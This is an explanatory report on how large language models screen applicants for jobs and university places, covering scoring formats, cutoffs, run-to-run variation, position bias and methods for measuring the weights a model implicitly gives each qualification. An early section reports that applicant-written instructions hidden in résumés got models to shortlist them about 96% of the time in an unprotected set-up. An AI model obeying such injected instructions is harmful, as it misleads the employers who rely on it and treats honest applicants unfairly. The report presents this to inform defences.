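# Large language models as advisers in hiring and university admissions: how they weigh candidates and how to test their choices

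## How language models are used to screen applicants

Employers and universities use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read applications and to score, shortlist or rank applicants. They do this mainly because a popular vacancy or a selective university draws more applications than staff can read with care. Whoever sets up a screening tool chooses the model, the instructions it receives, the answer format (such as a score or a yes or no) and the decision rule that turns answers into invitations and rejections. Changing any one of these can change who gets through.

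### One application, step by step

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe the stages of a screening system and test its central part on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. One résumé describes a backend software engineer with exactly what the job advertisement requires: three years' work in the programming language Go and experience of web interfaces, SQL databases and automated testing.

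First, software extracts the text from the uploaded file and often sorts it into a profile. If the software drops a table, for example, the model never receives the qualifications in it. The text also includes information irrelevant to the job, such as the applicant's name, and sometimes instructions from the applicant telling the model to shortlist the résumé. Roy and colleagues found that these instructions succeeded about 96% of the time in the least protected set-up they tried, but less than 6% of the time once they had marked off the résumé from the rules and told the model whose instructions to follow.

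The next step is the prompt, or instruction to the model, which contains the job's requirements, the employer's screening rules, the applicant's text and the answer format. The model then returns its judgment. MiniMax-M3, one of the four models in the experiment, gave the engineer's résumé a mean score of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 runs. The mean fell to 59.5 after the researchers deleted the evidence for three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 after they added three preferred qualifications to the original. When they asked for a plain yes or no instead, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

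Turning scores into decisions requires a rule, usually a cutoff or a ranking with a fixed number of places at the top. All three versions of the engineer pass with a cutoff of 55, but raising it to 65 excludes the weakened one. The same score can also mean different things depending on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer who switches models but keeps the old cutoff will therefore probably change the standard unintentionally.

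The last stage is human review. A recruiter or admissions officer sees the result, perhaps with the model's stated reasons, and makes the decision. How much is left for that person to decide varies widely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about all kinds of automated recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers who automate are likely making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Employers told the ICO that they mostly used the tools early, before any applicant had met a person, for graduate jobs and for jobs with many applicants. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a main finding was that many employers do not acknowledge that they are making automated decisions. The employers had volunteered to talk, so the findings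 describe them and not British employers in general.

### How a model produces a score, and why it can change

Language models work with tokens, chunks of text that are often a whole word or a short number. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw value for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these values into probabilities. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An applicant's score, such as 72, is generated in the same way as any other word in an answer, and there is no table of points for degrees or years of experience that a manager could read.

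The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If z(i) is the raw value of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose that only two scores are in contention for an applicant, 72 with a raw value of 2.0 and 68 with 1.8. At temperature 1 the applicant gets the 72 about 55% of the time and the 68 about 45% of the time. At temperature 0.1 the split is 88 to 12. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest value. With a cutoff of 70, the same résumé fails in nearly half of all runs at the first setting and in none at the last.

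In practice, temperature 0 removes most of the variation but not all of it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects that order, so how busy the server is can change which of two tokens with nearly equal values the model picks. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one open model was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer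 affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly, and a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. An organization can make the same change if it runs an open model on its own machines, but customers of commercial services usually cannot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers in its documentation to expect some variation even at temperature 0.

Rewording an answer about Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but models also sometimes reverse their verdicts, which can do harm. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two small, older OpenAI models reversed their verdicts when they judged the same material again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The material was not job applications, so the percentages do not apply to hiring.

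Newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an early difference between runs more chance to grow. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some of them do not accept temperature 0. They may also ignore the temperature setting without showing an error message, as OpenAI's reasoning models did in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models sat a graduate economics exam. Someone who sets the temperature to 0 should therefore still run the same applications twice.

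### Keyword filters, models trained on past decisions, and language models

Software sorted applications long before language models existed. The simplest kind looks for specific words or phrases. A filter set to find "relational databases" rejects the engineer above, whose résumé mentions PostgreSQL tables and SQL queries but not that phrase. Such a filter makes crude mistakes, but anyone can read its rule and predict its result.

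A second kind of program learns from past cases. A company feeds in old applications and its recruiters' decisions, and the program finds the combination of features that best predicts those decisions, including the prejudiced ones. In admissions, Virginia Tech's essay-reading program is somewhat similar, since the university trained it on earlier applicants' essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*).

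A general-purpose language model can recognize that PostgreSQL is a relational database, and it doesn't need records of past hires. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies use such models unmodified, though business secrecy makes reliable statistics unavailable. In that case, nobody at the employer has chosen how much a degree should count against two years' experience, and the model hasn't learned this from the employer's past decisions, but it still behaves as if it had a set way of weighing them.

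The implicit weight of an attribute is how much the model's judgment changes when that attribute of an applicant changes and everything else stays fixed. If s(x) is the mean score of application x over repeated runs, and x′ is the same application with one attribute altered, the implicit weight of that attribute is s(x′) − s(x). Only one attribute is altered because a combined change doesn't show how much each attribute contributed. Removing three qualifications together from the engineer's résumé lowered its score by 12.5 points, but each qualification did not necessarily account for a third of the drop. When Roy and colleagues estimated the effects separately, the required qualifications differed in their effect on the score in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model.

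University admissions often have no official weights to compare with a model's implicit ones. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, found that 88% of responding colleges use holistic review for at least some applicants, which means that staff judge academic record, other achievements and circumstances together instead of by formula. A model that scores applications under holistic review applies its own weights where the college deliberately set none.

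### How common the practice is

Nobody knows precisely how many organizations use language models to screen applicants. For hiring in the United States, the most useful figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff. In its December 2025 survey, 39% of respondents worked in organizations that use AI in human resources, and 27% in organizations that use it for recruiting. AI was used in human resources at 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The 27% is too high as an estimate of screening, because SHRM also counts writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as recruiting uses. The respondents came from SHRM's own panel, and SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large. The report also gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and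 1,722 in another.

Companies that sell help with résumés publish much higher numbers. Resume Genius reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Resume.org's August 2025 survey, summarized in HR Tech Feed's *Survey* (2025), found that 57% of companies use AI in hiring and that 79% of those use it to review résumés, or about 45% of all companies. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and the sellers have an interest in job seekers believing that a machine will read their applications.

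Official European figures are lower. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses used AI for any purpose, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the figure covers businesses with ten or more employees, and that 11.8% used AI to analyze written language. Résumé screening would fall into that category, so 11.8% is a rough upper limit on the share of businesses that screen this way. The true share could be higher, since a firm may not realize that the recruitment software it rents contains a language model. The share of applicants screened this way could also be well above the share of firms that do it, because large firms use AI more and receive more applications.

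Few US colleges reported using AI to review applications in the 2024–25 admissions cycle. Bloem and colleagues, who work at the College Board, the organization behind the SAT, found that 5% used it to sort and process applications for review, 3% to analyze written materials and 1% to score them. Another 16% were considering automated scoring. The survey went to about 2,800 institutions and 345 replied, but at most 277 answered the questions about AI, so the 1% is about three colleges. The survey also predates new tools that Gecker had reported at several universities by the end of 2025, including one at Caltech that interviews applicants on video about their research projects, for faculty to review afterward. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (January 2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI for essays and transcripts.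 Neither report gives a current percentage, and the College Board's figures are best read as a minimum.

### Why scarce places matter

An employer with ten interview slots cannot invite everyone who would do the job well, so whether an applicant is invited also depends on how the model scores the others. Suppose a model scores 200 applicants and gives the tenth-ranked 78 points and the eleventh 77. If a second run gives the eleventh 79 and leaves the other scores unchanged, that applicant gets the interview instead of the tenth, although nobody's qualifications have changed. A change in the model's implicit weights can have the same effect. If the model starts to give more credit for internships, applicants without one can lose interviews even though their own scores have not changed.

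When there are many applicants, many of them score close to the cutoff. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 applications for a first-year class of 7,000. If a tool gave that many people whole-number scores from 0 to 100, an average of 570 would share each score, with far more in the middle of the range. Moving a cutoff there by one point would change the decision for hundreds of people whom the tool can barely distinguish.

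An accurate answer in such cases might be that two applicants are equal, which is called abstention. Castleman and colleagues point out that many real systems do not allow abstention, because they have to return a list of the top candidates. The order of the files or an applicant's name may then break the tie.

### Reliability, validity and even-handedness

A screening tool needs three properties, and it can have any one of them without the others. Reliability is the degree to which the same applicants get the same result when someone repeats the assessment. Validity is the degree to which the result tracks relevant qualifications and ignores irrelevant traits. By Castleman and colleagues' criteria, an applicant who has all of a rival's qualifications plus another relevant one should be rated higher, and two applicants with the same relevant qualifications should be rated equally. Even-handedness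 is the degree to which equally qualified applicants from different groups get similar results, including in the mistakes the tool makes about them.

A tool that ranks applicants alphabetically by surname is perfectly reliable. It returns the same list every time, and the list is useless.

In the reverse case, a tool's scores swing by ten points from run to run, but their average over fifty runs puts applicants in the right order. The average is valid, but most organizations run each application only once, so an applicant's result depends partly on chance. According to test theory, if the errors are random, the correlation of a score with any outside measure, such as later job performance, cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with a second run. If two runs correlate at 0.64, a single run's score can correlate with the outside measure at 0.8 at most.

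A tool can also be valid without being even-handed. For example, a tool that picks the better-qualified of two applicants in 96 cases out of 100 is highly accurate, but it still disadvantages women if all four mistakes go against them. A lottery is even-handed but not valid, because it gives every group the same chance regardless of qualifications. It also draws different winners each time.

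## Choosing between scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings

An employer can ask a model whether to shortlist an applicant, how suitable the applicant is out of 100, or which of two applicants is stronger. The answer format affects how closely the result follows the applicants' qualifications and how much of the judgment a recruiter can check afterward. Roy and colleagues tried six formats on the same résumés with the same models, which isolates the effect of the format.

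### Six formats and what each leaves for people

| Answer format | What the model returns | What people can still check or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| 1 to 5 | One of five grades of suitability | The lowest passing grade, and how to break ties |
| 0 to 100 | A suitability score | The cutoff |
| Rubric | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each listed qualification | Each entry, and the rule that combines the entries |
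| Choice between two | The stronger applicant, or a tie | Which pairs to compare, and how to combine the results |
| Ranking of four | An order from strongest to weakest | How many applicants to take from each group |

A model that gives a yes-or-no answer finds the evidence, weighs it and sets the standard applicants must meet. A recruiter who doubts the answer has to reread the résumé. A score lets the employer set the standard, but two applicants can both get 70 for quite different reasons. Grades from 1 to 5 have the same drawback and also leave many applicants tied.

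A rubric splits the judgment into parts that a person can check one at a time. If the model marks SQL as present, a recruiter can look for the line that supports it. The employer also writes the rule for combining the entries, for example that an applicant needs every required qualification. Some rubrics use points instead of labels. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes one with six parts, each scored from 0 to 3 with reasons, for about 1,200 statements of purpose at Purdue University.

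Comparisons show who is stronger but not whether anyone is good enough. The best of four unqualified applicants still comes first.

Roy and colleagues point out that the format alone does not determine how much power the model has. A recruiter may review every yes-or-no recommendation, while software may turn rubric entries into rejections that nobody reviews.

### Résumés with known differences

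The 14 jobs in the experiment came from information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, Roy and colleagues took public recruitment material and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to sort the qualifications into required and preferred. The same model wrote a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones.

The researchers then picked three required and three preferred qualifications for each job and edited the baseline résumé, using a method from Castleman and colleagues. They either deleted the evidence for one or more of the required qualifications or added evidence for one or more of the preferred ones. There are seven ways to pick at least one item out of three, so each job had seven weakened résumés, seven strengthened ones and the baseline, for 15 per job and 210 in all. Since nothing else in the résumé changed,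 the researchers knew in advance which way each judgment should move.

Fifteen experts from these fields checked a selection of the edits. In 79.6% of 186 judgments, they agreed that the edit made the résumé weaker or stronger as intended. In the rest, they saw the opposite effect or called the two versions equal, although the edited passages were highlighted so they did not overlook the changes. A model that does not react to a single edit is therefore not always wrong.

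The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model judged each résumé 20 times at temperature 0, for a total of 16,800 judgments in a format such as the 0-to-100 score.

### Scores reacted most, and rubrics missed gaps

The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the average judgment moved the right way after an edit. For yes-or-no answers, this means the model shortlisted the weakened résumé less often than the baseline, or the strengthened one more often.

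| Edit | Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Three requirements removed | MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Three preferred qualifications added | MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
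| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 reacted most often in every row except DeepSeek-V4-Pro with one requirement removed, where the 1-to-5 grade reacted slightly more often.

Yes-or-no answers did poorly on added qualifications partly because of the test's design. The baseline résumé already meets every requirement, so a model that always shortlists it cannot shortlist an improved version more often. The results for removed qualifications are more worrying. Even when the résumé no longer met three of the requirements, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted it less often in only two of the 14 jobs.

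The comparison also somewhat favors fine scales, because even a small fall in the average counts. If scores changed at random, about seven of 14 would move the right way. Nemotron-3-Ultra's nine out of 14 for added qualifications is not far above that.

When filling in rubrics, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications but differed widely in how often they noticed missing ones. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, MiniMax-M3's rubric caught 26% of the gaps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's caught 87%, with the other two models in between. MiniMax-M3 had lowered its overall score in 13 of 14 jobs after the same edits, so it reacted to the weaker résumé but mostly failed to report what was missing. It may have inferred the missing skills from the rest of the text, since someone with three years of backend work has probably used a database. A recruiter who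 checks only the entries marked "absent" will miss these errors, because they are in the entries marked "present".

### How a yes-or-no answer hides the weights

Roy and colleagues also estimated the implicit weight of each qualification. For the required ones, their model of the score has the form

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + terms for combinations.

Here a is the baseline score for that job and model, and x₁ is 1 if the résumé lacks the first qualification and 0 if it has it. The coefficient b₁ is the change in score when only that qualification is missing. The last terms allow the combined effect of two or three missing qualifications to differ from the sum of their separate effects.

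The job description for the backend software engineer lists SQL, web interfaces and automated testing all as required, but MiniMax-M3 took off 7.7 points for missing SQL and only 1.7 each for missing web interfaces and missing testing. GPT-OSS-120B took off 19.6 points for SQL, 10.7 for web interfaces and 3.7 for testing. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, the score rose slightly without evidence of testing, by 2.0 and 0.7 points. Roy and colleagues give no error margins for these job-level figures, so the small ones may be noise.

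They then tested whether b₁, b₂ and b₃ could be equal. For required qualifications, the effects were unequal in 39 of 56 combinations with scores and in 15 with yes-or-no answers. For preferred qualifications, they were unequal in 27 combinations with scores and in 1 with yes-or-no answers.

The lower counts do not mean that a model weighs qualifications more equally when it answers yes or no. MiniMax-M3 gave the three versions of the engineer mean scores ranging from 59.5 to 81.2, yet shortlisted all three every time. Its preference for SQL would change a yes-or-no answer only for an applicant near its cutoff. An employer who tests a yes-or-no tool on clearly qualified applicants could therefore miss unequal weights that later decide borderline cases.

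### Pairs and rankings of four

In the paired comparisons, each of the four models saw a stronger and a weaker résumé in both orders and could call a tie. All four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, although some of the remaining answers may have been ties.

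For the rankings, the researchers showed four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to be ranked first, but its chance was highest when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the start of the list. An employer who always lists applicants by application date would therefore give some of them an advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

### Setting a cutoff

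To compare the models' cutoffs, Roy and colleagues looked for the score t that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. They measured the fit by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of the résumés the model shortlists that score t or more + share of the résumés it rejects that score below t).

Averaging the two shares matters when a model shortlists almost everyone. Suppose it shortlists 190 of 200 résumés. A cutoff of 0 matches 95% of the model's decisions, but the balanced accuracy is only 50% because the cutoff matches none of the ten rejections.

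| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy | A résumé scored 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% | Passes |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% | Passes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% | Fails |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% | Fails |

MiniMax-M3's three mean scores for the engineer are all above 53, which is consistent with its unanimous yes decisions. If the employer had kept a cutoff of 73 from another model, even the fully qualified baseline would have failed, with a score of 72.0.

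For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff reproduces the yes-or-no answers only moderately well, so an employer cannot expect the same shortlist from both formats. A good match shows only that a model's scores agree with its own yes-or-no answers. For example, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the engineer who lacked three requirements, and a cutoff of 53 preserves that leniency. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each kind of job. The formula works just as well with recruiters' decisions on a sample of résumés instead of the model's.

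A cutoff chosen for one scale may also not carry over to another. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade the same answers to mathematics, science, coding and writing tasks on 13 different scales, then converted all the scores to 0–100. Between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales, the converted score differed by more than 10 points for 5% of the answers in one mathematics set and for 24% in a test of following instructions. This is partly because the model tends to give certain numbers. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80, while on the 0-to-5 scale it gave full marks in 78.9%. Telling the model to give excellent answers the maximum score reduced such differences, though large ones remained on some tasks. The study did not test résumés, but an employer who switches from a 0-to-5 scale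 to a 0-to-100 scale may find that a cutoff of 3.5 is not equivalent to 70.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people and models agreed most closely on the shortest of three scales. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on each scale. Agreement, on a measure that reaches 1 when both give identical numbers, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. This conflicts with the résumé experiment less than it seems to, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, whereas the 1-to-5 format for résumés had only five categories. The number of available steps probably matters more than whether the scale ends at 5 or 100.

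### Matching the format to the decision

An organization that uses scores for the first screen and comparisons for the last few applicants needs to test each format separately. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge the same profiles by rating them, making yes-or-no decisions and ranking them in groups of four. They found no difference by applicants' names that remained significant after statistical correction in any format, but they warn that passing an audit in one format does not clear a tool for use in another.

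Comparing every pair of applicants takes too many judgments for a large first screen. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of applicants for scores, but with its square for pairs. For 200 applicants, an employer needs 200 scores or 19,900 paired judgments, which rises to 39,800 if each pair is judged in both orders. The 57,622 applications in Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) would make about 1.66 billion pairs. Ranking applicants in groups of four takes fewer judgments, but an applicant's place then depends on which three others are in the group.

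A 0-to-100 score is the best-supported choice for this stage. It requires one judgment per applicant, it changes with their qualifications, and the employer can move the cutoff when the number of places changes. A rubric entry is better for an indispensable qualification, such as a medical license, because an applicant who lacks it can still get a high overall score. The employer should first remove that qualification from some test résumés and check how often the model marks it as missing. A yes-or-no format is adequate for a simple minimum standard if it passes the same test, though Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no decisions would probably fail.

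Comparing two finalists directly lets a model weigh one application against the other, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites earlier work in which paired judgments agreed better with people's than separate ones did. But the choice can be unreliable when the two are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the separate scores that two models gave to competing answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to choose between the answers, the same models still named a winner, and often named a different one when asked again.

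When a model compares two candidates directly, irrelevant features can decide its choice. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that models favored assertive, wordy or flattering answers more when comparing two answers than when scoring each separately. When the researchers matched two answers in quality, the models tended to pick a winner rather than call a tie, but often gave both the same score when scoring them separately. Among finalists, direct comparison could therefore favor the more assertive writer.

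Ten finalists make only 45 pairs, so an employer can ask the model to compare each pair in both orders. If the two answers contradict each other, the employer should treat the pair as tied and have people break the tie. A completed rubric for each finalist may be more useful to an interview panel than the model's choice of winner, because the panel can check the entries.

**An essay score.** For essays, paired comparison has stronger evidence behind it. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, asked models which of two essays was better, in both orders, and counted contradictions as ties. They then fitted a score s to each essay so that the probability of essay i beating essay j is

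1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

An essay with a one-point lead over another has a 73% chance of winning when the two are compared. The researchers sampled 5,000 pairs instead of judging all of them. On a set of school essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human marks was 0.653 when it compared pairs and 0.509 when it scored each essay directly, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models are now old. The method also stretches the results so that the best essay in the pool gets the top mark and the worst gets the bottom mark. That is acceptable for filling a fixed number of places, but not for comparing applicants from different years.

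Direct scores from newer models bunch together in the middle. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*). When human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The models gave about 12 points too many to assignments that people had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to those marked 70 or above. Stretching out the models' marks restored the spread but also enlarged the errors.

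A detailed rubric does not reliably help. In the same experiment, the university's full rubric improved no model's accuracy and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Scoring criterion by criterion helped Gemini, while choosing a degree class first and then a mark within it helped Claude. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a single overall score with separate scores for traits such as grammar and cohesion. The best model's agreement with human markers was 0.60 on a set of essays given an overall score, but only 0.32 on a different set scored on six traits. Because the essays differed, the format may not explain the whole gap. Full descriptions of each score level improved agreement on the overall score but worsened it on the trait scores.

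Examples of marked work can even be misleading. In Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models that saw such examples gave 275 physics essays an average mark close to the human average, but their agreement with people on which essays were better stayed near zero. This matters when places are limited, because selection then depends on the order of the candidates.

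A college that wants a score for each essay should start by asking the model for one overall score and test it on essays its own staff have marked. Kucia and colleagues found that a small marked sample is often enough to show that a model is consistently too harsh and to correct its scores, at least for traits such as grammar. The correction doesn't change the order of the essays, so the college has to check the order separately.

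At Virginia Tech, one person and a model each score an essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. If a model's scores bunch in the middle, this rule mostly sends the best and worst essays to a second reader and doesn't catch errors of one or two points near the middle. The university trained its model for this task, so its scores may bunch less than those of a general-purpose model.

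## Measuring how a model weighs one qualification against another

An employer who gets a score from 0 to 100 for every applicant still doesn't know how many points the model deducts for a missing year of experience, or whether a better degree makes up for it. Roy and colleagues estimated such effects for three qualifications at a time. Economists and sociologists developed a more general method for studying people. They invent applicants who differ in known ways, collect judgments of them and calculate how much each difference affected the judgments. The method suits language models because thousands of judgments from a model cost little.

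### From invented applicants to weights

The procedure has five steps.

1. List the attributes that might matter and choose a few values for each. For a software job these could be 1, 3 or 5 years of experience, SQL or no SQL, and a bachelor's or a master's degree.
2. Write one application for every combination of values. This is a factorial design, and here it takes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 applications.
3. Have the model judge each application several times, and average the results.
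4. Fit a regression, a calculation that finds the weights whose sum comes closest to the average scores.
5. Read off the weights, and divide one by another to get a trade-off rate.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this equation for freelancers (numbered i) and the projects they might be hired for (numbered j):

score(i,j) = α + Σ β(k)·x(i,k) + Σ δ(n)·m(i,j,n) + ε(i,j)

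Here α is the expected score of a reference freelancer who fits the project in every respect. Each x(i,k) is 1 if freelancer i differs from the reference in characteristic k, for example by having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's, and 0 otherwise. Each m(i,j,n) is 1 if freelancer i fails to match project j in respect n, for example by having too little experience, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients β(k) and δ(n) are the implicit weights, measured in score points, and the sums run over all characteristics k and all kinds of mismatch n. The error term ε(i,j) is the part of the score that the weighted sum doesn't explain.

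Each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations, so researchers who need human judges often test only some of them. In a German survey about fair wages, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues showed people 144 of 1,296 possible descriptions of workers (*Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, 2026). They chose the 144 so that the effects of the attributes could still be told apart.

In a conjoint experiment, a related method, judges choose between two applicants who differ in several attributes. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) used this method with 1,725 professionals in the UK and the US who had hired people. Because judges must pick one of two CVs, they cannot give everyone a high mark, and they cannot always favor the socially acceptable candidate without giving up other attributes they value.

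### Why real applications give a different answer

Last year's applicants have correlated attributes, so a regression on them, though simpler to run, can give misleading results. Suppose a model adds two points for long experience and nothing for a master's degree. If 40 of the 50 applicants with a master's have long experience, but only 10 of the 50 without one do, the first group averages 1.6 extra points and the second 0.4. The degree then appears to be worth 1.2 points. In a factorial design, half of each group has long experience, so both groups average one extra point and the degree correctly appears to be worth nothing.

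A regression on the real applicants could correct this error, because some of them have the degree without the experience. But it fails when nearly everyone with one attribute also has the other. It also cannot correct for things nobody recorded, such as how well an applicant writes.

The factorial design sacrifices realism because it includes combinations of attributes that almost no real applicant has, and it counts every combination equally, however rare. The weights describe how the model reacts to each attribute, but an employer who wants to know which applicants the tool will pass still has to run it on a realistic pool.

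### An experiment with 172,800 pairs

Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a European online marketplace for freelancers, built 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers in France. The profiles varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, past employers, education and first name. (The values they list would give 21,600 combinations, and they do not explain the difference.) The researchers paired every profile with each of 16 project briefs, which varied in the client's first name and company size, remote or on-site work, and full-time or part-time work. Every brief required five years' experience and JavaScript or TypeScript with Node.js, at €400 a day.

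That made 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that the platform used, scored each pair three times at temperature 0. Each time, it rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and justified the rating in at most two sentences. The three scores differed in 2.48% of pairs, and never by more than one point. The average score was about 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

The reference freelancer is a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match with the project. The table lists the main ways other profiles differ from his.

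| Difference from the reference freelancer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No past projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| A distant skill (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| A daily rate above or below the offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Only one past project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| A close skill (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
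| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Dividing two of these numbers gives a trade-off rate. Too little experience lowers a candidate's score by 2.25 points and a distant skill lowers it by 0.7, and 2.25 / 0.7 ≈ 3.2. Gemini therefore penalized a lack of experience about as much as three distant skill mismatches. The weights can also be added to compare whole candidates. A freelancer with five years' experience who knows the wrong framework and has never worked on the platform loses 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 points. A junior developer who matches the project perfectly in everything except experience loses 2.25 points, and so scores lower than the freelancer.

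The model seems to have treated the project's requirement of five years' experience as a threshold. Junior profiles, with one year, scored 2.25 points lower than profiles with five, or about 0.56 points per missing year, but going from five years to nine added only 0.07 points in total. A per-year rate would therefore mislead anyone who used it above five years. Trade-off rates are also unreliable when the denominator is small. A distant skill lowers the score about 12 times as much as a missing master's degree, but because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 14.

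Measuring a model's weights can raise questions nobody had thought to ask, as it did with daily rates. Gemini took points off candidates who asked for less than the client offered. In its justifications, it gave limited experience as a possible explanation for a low rate, even though the profile stated the candidate's experience. Someone who lowered their rate because they needed work soon would lose points.

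### What an R-squared of 0.90 means

R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that the weighted sum accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.90 with a simple sum. A random forest, a more flexible method that allows attributes to interact, reached 0.93 on the same data. For these profiles, a simple sum describes the scores nearly as well as the more flexible method, which justifies adding up the weights as in the example of the junior developer.

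The sum leaves a tenth of the variance in scores unexplained. Since the scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, its typical error for an individual applicant is 1.3 × √0.1 ≈ 0.4 points, which is more than the penalty for a close skill mismatch. The sum will therefore often put applicants near a cutoff on the wrong side of it.

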